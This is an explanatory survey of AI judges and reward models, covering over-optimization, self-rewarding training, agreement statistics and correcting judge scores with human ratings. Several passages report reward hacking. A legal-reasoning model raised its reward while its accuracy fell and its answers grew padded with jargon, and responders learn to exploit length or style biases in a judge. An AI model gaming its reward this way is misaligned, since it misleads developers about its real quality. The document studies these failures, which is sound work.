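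Training on a reward doesn't always improve quality at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on an imperfect reward for legal reasoning. As the reward rose, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test set, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

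### SELF-J's best-of-32 test

Ye and Ng tested their judges as reward models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo across 805 prompts. WizardLM-13B wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a judge chose one. The table also gives each judge's correlation with GPT-4's scores for Vicuna-13b, whose responses the team had used to train these judges.

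| Method of choosing | Correlation × 100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 12.0% |
| Judge trained on similarity only | 38.8 | 14.5% |
| SELF-J | 56.7 | 15.9% |
| Judge trained on self-ratings only | 45.1 | 17.2% |

All three judges helped, but the one with the highest correlation didn't help the most. Ye and Ng attribute this to best-of-N selection comparing only responses to the same prompt.

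A judge whose scores correlate better with true quality can still be worse at picking the better answer to each prompt. Suppose two answers to a prompt about eggs have true qualities of 8 and 6, and two answers to a prompt about code have 4 and 2. One judge scores the four answers 6.5, 7.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Its correlation with true quality is 0.76 because it scores the code answers below the egg answers, but it picks the worse answer to both prompts. A second judge scores them 6, 4, 6 and 4. It picks the better answer both times, although its correlation is only 0.45.

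Another of Ye and Ng's tests supports this explanation. They ranked 95 chatbots by their average scores on the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty canceled out. SELF-J's large lead disappeared here too: its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.65 for the judges trained on self-ratings. The evidence that SELF-J is worse at selection is weaker. The 1.3-point difference in win rate is about ten of the 805 prompts, and GPT-4, not people, decided which responses won.

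Ye and Ng also tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt, and the win rate improved with more responses. They saw no over-optimization, though 32 responses is a mild test for it.

The same point applies to much of reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common algorithm that Yang and colleagues used, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely. If the judge scores every response about eggs two points too high, subtracting the average removes the error. Developers who want a reward model should therefore check how well it ranks responses to the same prompt.

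### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding Language Models

So far the judge has stayed the same while the responder changed. An alternative is to let the judge change as well. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Llama 2 70B, for both jobs. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round then had four steps:

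1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. It scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, following a fixed set of instructions, and the system averaged the scores.
4. The system paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, dropped ties, and trained the model on the pairs.

The training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

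−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

where w is the response with the higher score, l is the one with the lower score, π gives their probabilities under the model in training, and π₀ gives them under a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the copy.

Two rounds raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%, with GPT-4 deciding the winners. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows. They report that its judgments also got closer to human rankings. Neither round included new examples of judging, so the judge changed only because it shared its weights with the responder.

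A model wrote the 1,630 judging examples, but the team kept only those whose scores matched people's rankings of the same responses, so the method still relies on human labels. Over-optimization also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates under DPO and similar methods rise and then fall, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

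*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for the judge. The model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares judgments of the same response and picks the better one. The better and worse judgments form pairs for preference training, just as responses do. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave better results than the Self-Rewarding method, and the model's scores moved closer to those of both people and GPT-4. But the method needed a control on length, because responses otherwise kept getting longer. The meta-judge is the same model as the judge, so it can't be relied on to correct a bias toward long answers that both share.

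### J-Zero

J-Zero, whose Challenger sets tasks for a Solver, uses a separate Judge and updates it without using its own scores as labels. Each round trains one model at a time while the other two stay fixed:

1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps. Its reward is 1 minus the Judge's average score for the Solver's answers, with a penalty for setting similar tasks.
2. The Solver trains for 15 steps, with the Judge's score as its reward. It works on the tasks where the scores of its answers vary most.
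3. The Judge trains for 8 steps with the Bradley–Terry loss, on equal numbers of Solver–Challenger pairs and assembled-answer pairs.

Chu and colleagues compared this with a version whose Judge never changed. In the table, the Solver started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the scores are averages over 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 3 open-ended ones.

| Judge | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
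| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, fixed | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.6 | 22.3 |

With the larger Judge, the two versions improved together for three rounds. The version with the fixed Judge then leveled off, while the other was still improving in the tenth round. Chu and colleagues conclude that the fixed Judge could no longer distinguish the Solver's good answers from its bad ones.

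Updating the Judge helped in every comparison, but the fixed Judge produced most of the improvement. Other language models scored the open-ended answers. On those benchmarks, the smaller fixed Judge beat the larger one by 3.2 points, nearly as much as updating the larger Judge added. The gain also depended on the responder. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead of Qwen, the complete method raised the open-ended average only from 17.0 to 17.3.

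The Judge itself improved on an outside benchmark, RM-Bench, where its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds. On the hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more polished style, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while on the easy ones it fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. The Judge apparently came to rely less on polish. Such reliance is the kind of weakness a Solver in training would otherwise exploit.

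The Challenger's reward has a weakness in principle, because it compares the Judge's scores for different tasks and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how those scores relate. A task may look hard only because the Judge gives low scores to every answer on that subject. The Solver's reward doesn't have this problem because its training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same task.

### S³Gym: good judgments without improvement

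*S³Gym* (2026) tests whether models can learn from their own judgments in seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Tetris and a form of chess. A model plays practice games and scores each of its moves. The game's own program also scores the moves, but the model doesn't see those scores. The model then learns from the practice games in one of three ways before playing a harder version. It can reread its past moves and its scores for them, read a summary that it wrote of them, or train on them. The first two methods leave its weights fixed.

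Seven models, including GPT-5.5, tried the first two ways and made about 116,000 moves. The rate at which the models' scores agreed with the program about whether a move had earned anything ranged from 50% in chess to 88% in Plants vs. Zombies. Agreement was high in several games partly because most moves earn nothing. A model's agreement with the program had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its gain at the next test. Each test had only three games, so the gains were noisy enough to hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

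A model can identify a good move without being able to explain why it was good. In one case, GPT-5.5 summarized its experience of Plants vs. Zombies as advice to build up resources and defend early. The advice was sensible but left out where the zombies were and when they would arrive, and the model's score fell from 38.7 to 32.3.

The third way used ordinary fine-tuning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on moves that it had scored highly, after the system had removed or corrected the moves with low scores. Over 19 rounds, the model's score in a game of repeated cooperation and cheating rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score dropped from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. Three other games showed no change, and two showed small or temporary gains. Possible causes of the drop include unreliable self-scoring and differences between the practice games and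 the tests.

### Keeping pace or drifting together

The case for updating the judge is that a fixed one becomes outdated as the responder changes. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much retraining might help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained judge for each, the final quality rises by

βd log k

Going from one judge to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes these diminishing returns. The formula assumes α and β stay the same from one stage to the next. It also assumes that each new judge learns from fresh labels of true quality, which a judge trained on its own scores does not have.

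Without fresh information, the judge and the responder may drift into the same errors. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified loop in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose a model wrongly says to boil an egg for twelve minutes 60% of the time and correctly says six minutes 40% of the time. If training gives equal weight to this reward and to a penalty for KL divergence from the current model, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The wrong answer's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same loop would have made the model nearly always right. Training on majority-vote labels also reinforces whichever answer is more common at the start. This explains how such rewards can work well in subjects where a model is usually right, and the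 paper cites results in which they beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

Judges that favor their own outputs could make the drift worse. In five of the seven games in *S³Gym*, models credited their own worthless moves more often than they dismissed their good ones. In chess, they wrongly credited 36.5% of moves and wrongly dismissed 13.9%. These errors show overconfidence but not necessarily favoritism, because each model scored only its own moves and might have been just as generous to another model's.

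Even if a judge really does favor its own writing, this might do little harm in a loop like Self-Rewarding. Both responses in every pair come from the same model, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to all its own writing cancels out. But a bonus that is larger for responses more typical of the model could do harm, because training would then reward the model for producing even more typical responses.

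J-Zero's Judge could instead learn to recognize the Solver's style, because in half of its training pairs the Solver's answer is always labeled as better. The image judge trained on human and model captions similarly learned to recognize who wrote them. The Solver would then earn higher scores just for writing in its usual style. The improvement on RM-Bench's hard comparisons is evidence that style didn't come to dominate the Judge's scoring, since that test uses responses from outside the loop and penalizes a preference for style.

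A judge seems to keep pace with the model it scores when its updates include information from outside its own judgments. J-Zero's labels came from how the answers were made, and its Judge improved even though many of those labels were wrong in the early rounds. When the labels come from the judge's own judgments, the results depend much more on how good those judgments were at the start.

A developer can also keep the judge fixed while the responder trains. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to continue web text, using a much stronger model to judge the continuations. Judges preferred the results to those of ordinary training in up to 86.3% of comparisons. A fixed judge can't drift with the responder, but the responder can still learn to exploit it.

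In either case, you can't tell from the training scores when training has started to go wrong. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the reward on the training questions averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, when the responder was already past its best. The team detected the decline only because a second judge, from a different company, scored responses to a separate set of prompts. That judge cost at least 20 times as much per token, so they ran it once every 20 steps instead of on every response.

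## Checking the scores against human ratings

A developer who trains a judge without human ratings still needs some to check whether its scores match people's opinions. Usually, people and the judge score the same sample of responses, and the developer compares the two sets of scores. A judge can do well on one of the several measures of agreement and badly on another.

### Measures of agreement

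Suppose people rate five answers to the egg question on a scale from 0 to 9, and two judges score the same answers.

| Answer | Human rating | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, or seven from the fridge, then cold water | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Six minutes, then cold water | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Six or seven minutes | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Boil it until it's done | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Twelve minutes | 3 | 1 | 4 |

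Judge A puts the answers in the right order but scores all of them two or three points too low. Judge B has the right average and is never more than a point off, but it swaps the top two answers and the bottom two. The common measures compare them as follows:

- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human rating. It is 2.2 for A and 0.8 for B.
- Pearson correlation, r, measures the fit to a straight line. With s for the judge's scores, h for the human ratings and bars for averages, r = Σ(s − s̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)²). It is 0.98 for A and 0.88 for B.
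- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order matters. It is 1 for A and 0.8 for B.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do. Five answers make ten pairs, of which A gets all ten right and B gets eight.
- Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. It is 1 for A and 0.6 for B.

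A judge is calibrated if each score it gives equals the average human rating of the answers that receive that score. For example, the answers it scores 5 should have an average human rating of 5. Judge A is badly calibrated, since people gave a 7 to the answer it scored 5. But calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. A judge that gave every answer here a 5.6, the average human rating, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which answers were better.

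Judge A is better for choosing the best of five answers, because B picks the second-best. But B is better if a system withholds answers that score below 5. With B's scores, the system shows the three answers that people rated above 5, while A's scores would make it withhold one of them, "six or seven minutes".

Ties can greatly change the results. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and another judge did so 16.9% of the time, mostly because of ties. Tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau, adjusts for ties.

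Results also depend on whether the measure pools responses to different prompts. If it does, a judge can raise its correlation by recognizing hard subjects, as SELF-J may have done with code. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by computing accuracy, Spearman correlation and tau-b for each prompt, then averaging each across prompts.

### Single responses and whole models

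A judge can rank chatbots correctly even if its scores for single responses are inaccurate. Suppose one chatbot's answer to every prompt is 0.3 points better than another's, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. On any one prompt, the judge gives the better answer the higher score only 54% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, most of the errors cancel out, and the better chatbot gets the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who looked only at the averages wouldn't know that the single scores were unreliable.

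Bias doesn't cancel this way. If the judge adds half a point for length, and only the worse chatbot writes long answers, that chatbot can score higher no matter how many prompts the developer uses.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' responses. Five general-purpose models judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows the models' agreement with users' votes, measured by kappa, and with the ranking of nine chatbots those votes produced.

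| Judge | Single votes (kappa) | Ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A tau of 0.89 means that the judge ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots as people did. The top two judges reached this tau despite low agreement on single votes. Averaging didn't make up for low agreement in every judge, and Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Before running the study, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median tau would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

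The kappa values probably understate how good the judges are. Each comparison has only one user's vote, and that user may have voted carelessly or had unusual taste. Han and Kim also left out users' votes for a tie but let the judges declare ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement.

For 23 pairs of chatbots, people clearly preferred one of the two. Each of the top two judges could reliably identify the preferred chatbot from 25 verdicts in 22 of these pairs. Doing so from human votes took 50 or more votes in eight pairs. Luna could not do so in 16 of the 23 pairs even with up to 100 verdicts, which suggests bias more than random error.

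A developer with no human votes might instead check one judge against another from a different company. Flash-Lite and Haiku reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so the check added nothing. When Han and Kim paired either of them with Luna, the two judges reached the same clear conclusion on only eight pairs and were right on seven. The check filtered out most of Luna's mistakes but left most comparisons undecided. A developer can't tell from two judges' agreement which of these situations applies.

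A rank correlation can also be high because the chatbots are easy to tell apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on judging search results, warns that adding systems of very different quality inflates the figure. Suppose a judge ranks the three best chatbots in reverse order, which gives a tau of −1. If the developer adds seven weaker chatbots that the judge ranks correctly, 42 of the 45 pairs are in the right order and tau rises to 0.87, even though the judge still can't help the developer choose among the best three.

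### A judge that kept the human ranking

In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) gave Gemini-3-pro the correct answers to 280 questions about text, audio, video and images and had it score three models' responses. Three people scored the same responses on the same scale, from 0 to 5. In all four categories, the judge's scores ranked the models in the same order as the average human scores.

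Shih and colleagues report that the judge's scores were typically 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average, but their detailed results are more complicated. The table gives the judge's average score minus the three human raters' average.

| Model | Text | Audio | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.37 |

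The judge was mostly stricter than people with Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 but more generous with Gemini-2.5. Over all 12 cells the differences average almost exactly zero, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't remove them. On video questions, the judge doubled Gemini's lead over Phi-4, from 0.71 points to 1.42. It may favor models from its own family, or it may just spread its scores more widely than people do. The ranking doesn't show any of this, because it stays the same when the gaps grow. With only three models, random scores would also match the human order in one category out of six on average.

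### Rater disagreement as a limit

People disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge can't agree with all of them. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a judge that picks the more popular response will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without having any information they lack.

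There is a similar limit for ratings. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion plus an independent random error, and two people's ratings have a correlation of c. A judge that reports the shared opinion exactly then has a correlation of √c with one person's ratings, and with the average of k people's ratings its correlation is

√(kc / (1 + (k − 1)c))

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports correlations between raters of 0.74 for summary quality and 0.41 for prompt quality. For prompts, a judge's correlation could be at most 0.64 with one rater and 0.82 with the average of three. A judge that reached 0.60 against single ratings would look mediocre but be close to the limit.

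The calculation treats disagreement among human raters as error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that this variation isn't necessarily noise to remove. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), many studies reduce each response's human ratings to a single label before comparing them with a judge's. If half the raters give a response 2 and the other half give it 8, its average is 5, the same as a response everyone rates 5. A judge that scores both responses 5 is then counted as fully correct.

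When a judge disagrees with human raters, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In Han and Kim's study, the three cheapest judges all contradicted the user's vote in 15.8% of comparisons where none of them declared a tie. If each judge had disagreed with the user independently of the others, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the user may have picked a response that most readers would consider worse. Each comparison has only one vote, so it's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which users agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve models all chose the same response.

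Adding more judge models can't replace adding more human raters if the models make the same mistakes. If the errors of 32 judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error only about as much as averaging the scores of two independent judges.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test asks whether a judge could take the place of one of the human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 responses:

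1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each response, measure how close the judge's score is to the remaining raters' scores, and how close the absent rater's score is.
3. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the absent rater, and how often the absent rater is at least as close as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. If so, the judge beats that rater.
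5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people rate an answer about eggs 7, 6 and 8, and the judge gives it a 7. The root-mean-square distance from the first two people's ratings is 0.71 points for the judge and 1.58 for the third person, so the judge agrees with them more closely than the third person does on this response.

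The allowance ε lets a judge pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts cost the most.

They tested six models from 2024 on ten collections of human labels. At least one model passed on each of nine collections, though on one of them only after seeing examples of human ratings. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another (66%), but didn't significantly beat any of the three raters. Each rater had judged only about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had two raters, so excluding one left a single opinion to compare with. Failing on data like this may only mean that there are too few ratings.

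*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had a more extreme version of the same problem, as its 288 raters judged ten pairs each. It instead reported the average share of cases in which the model did at least as well as the absent rater, which doesn't require a separate test for each person.

That average can mislead too. Of the six models, Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with human ratings on the summaries (0.12) but the highest average share (0.62). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others. If most summaries get a 5, a model that nearly always gives a 5 will usually be close to the human ratings without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

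The test also uses the raters' collective opinion as the standard, so if all three like cheerful padding, a judge model that scores it highly will pass.

### What preference benchmarks can show

Most papers on judges report accuracy on benchmarks of response pairs, whose labels come from several kinds of sources. The table shows results for J1, which trained only on constructed pairs, and for its seed model, Llama-3.3-70B.

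| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Seed model | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Answer keys and automatic checks | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs constructed to separate accuracy from style | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| RewardBench | Mixed | 85.4 | 93.3 |

Training improved J1's accuracy by 7 to 13 points on three of the benchmarks but by only 0.4 points on human votes. The Self-Taught Evaluator's gains were similarly uneven. J1 had mainly become better at finding mistakes, but a developer who saw only RewardBench might conclude that it had become much better at predicting what people like. Within PPE Correctness, the largest gain was in mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%, and J1's training data had included mathematics pairs.

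Rater disagreement may explain part of the small gain on human votes. The best PPE Preference score that Whitehouse and colleagues list is 68.3%, and even the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%. GPT-4o scored 67.1%, higher than J1, but only 57.6% on PPE Correctness. A smaller seed model, Llama-3.1-8B, had more room to improve, and its accuracy on human votes rose from 56.4% to 60.3%.

Each kind of label measures something different. Human votes show whether a judge predicts people's choices, including those made for bad reasons. Answer keys show whether it can recognize a correct answer, so they are of little use for tasks that don't have one, such as writing a condolence letter. Constructed pairs show whether it detects a particular kind of flaw. Labels from another model show only whether the two models agree, which limits Ye and Ng's tests because they used GPT-4 in place of human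 raters.

Benchmarks for image judges often mix labels from different sources. VL-RewardBench combines human-verified labels with labels from AI models, while Multimodal RewardBench uses known correct answers and human experts' judgments. The judge in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* improved much more on VL-RewardBench than on Multimodal RewardBench. The difference may come from the judge's training pairs rather than the label sources, because the pairs imitated the invented details that VL-RewardBench often tests for.

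Some differences on these benchmarks are too small to rule out chance. The largest judge that Li and colleagues trained on edited captions led GPT-4o by 3.6 standard errors on VL-RewardBench, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On Multimodal RewardBench, the two were so close that a clear result would have needed about 13 times as many pairs. Their experiments with best-of-N selection also showed that a higher rank on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a more useful judge.

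### Correcting a judge's average with a few human ratings

A developer can use a biased judge to estimate a chatbot's average quality if people rate a random sample of the responses. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 responses and the average is 5.0. People rate a random 200 of them and give an average of 6.3, while the judge's average for the same 200 is 5.1. The judge is 1.2 points too low on this sample, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 5.0 + 1.2 = 6.2.

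The corrected estimate is better than the human average of 6.3 because it allows for a difference between the sample and the whole collection. The judge scored the sample slightly higher, which suggests that the sample happened to contain somewhat better responses.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Its general form is

corrected average = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

where H is the average human rating, J_all is the judge's average for all the responses and J_sample is its average for the ones that people rated. The example uses λ = 1. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ratings, the best value is 0, which ignores the judge. With many judged responses, the best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human ratings from the judge's scores. For yes-or-no labels and λ = 1, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected average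 is unbiased whatever the sample size.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and human ratings. The judge's scores account for a share r² of the variation in the ratings. The average of that part is known almost exactly, because the judge has scored every response. The human sample has to estimate only the rest, so n human ratings are worth about

n / (1 − r²)

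ratings without a judge. At r = 0.59, r² is 0.348 and 200 ratings are worth about 307. This assumes a very large number of judged responses. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a version for a limited number, N:

n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

With 2,000 judged responses in total, the 200 human ratings are equivalent to about 291 without a judge. A better judge reduces the number of human ratings needed much further. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with r² = 0.70 and 2,000 judged responses, where 65 human ratings are enough. By the formula, those 65 are equivalent to about 200.

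Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, human ratings combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about one and a half times as many human ratings alone. SELF-J's correlation of 0.59 with GPT-4's scores would give an r² of about 0.35, just short of the first threshold. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a marginal gain from the standard method on 5,360 comparisons, because the model's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. A version that first identified the comparisons where the model and people were likely to agree did better.

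The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with human ratings. Arawjo gives an example with simulated data, in which a student rewrites a feedback tool's instructions to make its writing plainer and shorter. The change improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores fall by 0.08 because it favors long answers. On 15 items that the student rates by hand for each version, the judge's agreement with the student is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That agreement could easily lead a developer to trust the judge's uncorrected scores. The corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

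In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because a precise judge produces narrow error bars, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

The correction works only if people rate a random sample of responses, not the ones that look most interesting. Arawjo recommends at least 30 ratings for each system under comparison. The developer also can't use the same ratings to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on the sample than it is on other responses.

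### The RAT study: 5,000 judge labels and 200 trusted ones

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, tested how much a weak judge adds. They studied systems that look up documents before answering a question, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the answers were correct. The trusted labels came from comparing each answer with the data set's reference answer, so they stand in for human ratings.

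The judge marked 88% to 94% of the correct answers as correct, but it also marked 32% to 43% of the wrong ones as correct. Overall, it marked more than half of all answers as correct, when about 21% were.

For one of the systems, von Däniken and colleagues started with 200 trusted labels and added 5,000 from the judge, using a statistical model that allowed for the judge's error rates. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The typical error of the estimate barely changed, from 2.32 to 2.30 points.

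The formula above predicts nearly the same result, although their statistical model isn't prediction-powered inference. With the judge's error rates for this system, r² is about 0.13, so 200 trusted labels should be worth about 230. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the narrowing they observed corresponds to about 235 trusted labels. The 5,000 judge labels therefore added about as much precision as 35 more trusted ones. More judge labels would hardly have helped, because even an unlimited supply can't make n trusted labels worth more than n/(1 − r²).

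### When the saving is at most a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate a model that is as good as the judge or better. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are good, and let a be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

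then r² is at most 0.5, and n labels are worth at most 2n.

For example, suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge's verdicts are most informative if it catches all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly marks 100 right ones as wrong. In this case r² is 0.44, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. Any other mix of 100 mistakes gives a smaller saving. A judge that approved every answer would also make 100 mistakes and be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would provide no information.

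The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Both the true labels and the judge's verdicts are yes or no.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the prompts to predict where the judge will go wrong.
- The judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates.

The last assumption fails when judging is much easier than answering, or when the judge is much stronger than the model. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues also extend the theorem to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, if the evaluation uses the standard correction.

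In experiments with judges from 2024 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, savings with yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges evaluated Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's savings came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using probabilities helped a little, and savings with one other model then slightly exceeded a factor of two.

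Without correction, a judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of true-or-false questions correctly and marks other models by its own answers. One model gets the same 80% right plus half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. It disagrees with the judge only on the 10% that it alone gets right, so the judge scores it 90%. A second model gets everything right and disagrees with the judge on 20%, so the judge scores it 80%.

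The theorem covers yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't apply directly to human ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. The formula with r² still applies, and by that formula a judge's scores would need a correlation above 0.71 with the human ratings to reduce the number of ratings needed by more than half.

### Fitting scores to a human scale

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but doesn't change the score of any single response. A developer who wants each score to match a human rating can fit a line to the sample that people rated:

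fitted score = a + b × judge's score

The constants a and b minimize the sum of the squared errors. For Judge A in the first table, a is 2.28 and b is 0.98. Its scores of 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 become 8.1, 7.2, 5.2, 4.2 and 3.3, and the mean absolute error falls from 2.2 to 0.3. For Judge B, the error falls only from 0.8 to 0.76, because Judge B ranks the answers in the wrong order and a rising line can't change that order. Five answers are far too few in practice, and the developer should measure the error on responses not used in the fit.

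A line may not fit well if the judge uses its scale unevenly, for example by giving nearly everything a 7 or an 8. The developer can replace each score with the average human rating of the responses that received it. For yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues similarly replace each score with the probability that a response with that score is good. This method takes more human ratings than fitting a line, because each score needs enough rated examples of its own.

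Fitted scores vary less than human ratings do. If the correlation between the two is 0.59, the standard deviation of the fitted scores is 0.59 times that of the ratings, so few responses get a very high or very low score. Keeping uncertain scores closer to the average minimizes errors. But if a system shows only responses that score at least 8, it may reject nearly everything, including many responses that people would rate 8 or 9.

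To avoid this, the developer can stretch the scores until they vary as much as human ratings, but this increases the average squared error. If human ratings have a variance of 1 and r = 0.59, that error is 1 − r² = 0.65 for the fitted line and 2(1 − r) = 0.82 for the stretched scores.

Showing a judge some examples of human ratings can have a similar effect without any formula. When Calderon and colleagues put four rated summaries in the prompt, the share of raters that GPT-4o mini beat rose from zero to an average of 77%, in repeated trials with three raters and 100 summaries. They say this happened because the examples brought the spread of the model's scores closer to that of the human ratings. The correlation between the model's scores and the ratings also rose, from 0.49 to 0.60. A linear rescaling of the scores could not have raised it, so the examples also helped the model tell good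 summaries from bad ones.

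## Errors on unfamiliar prompts, models and styles

A judge's accuracy on a test applies to the prompts and responses in that test. On different ones it may do much worse, and the scores themselves give no warning. Training a responder on a judge's scores causes one such change, but others happen without it:

- New kinds of prompt. A judge that trained on questions about cooking and travel has to score answers about tax law.
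- New responders. The prompts stay the same, but another model writes the answers, with its own style and its own typical mistakes.
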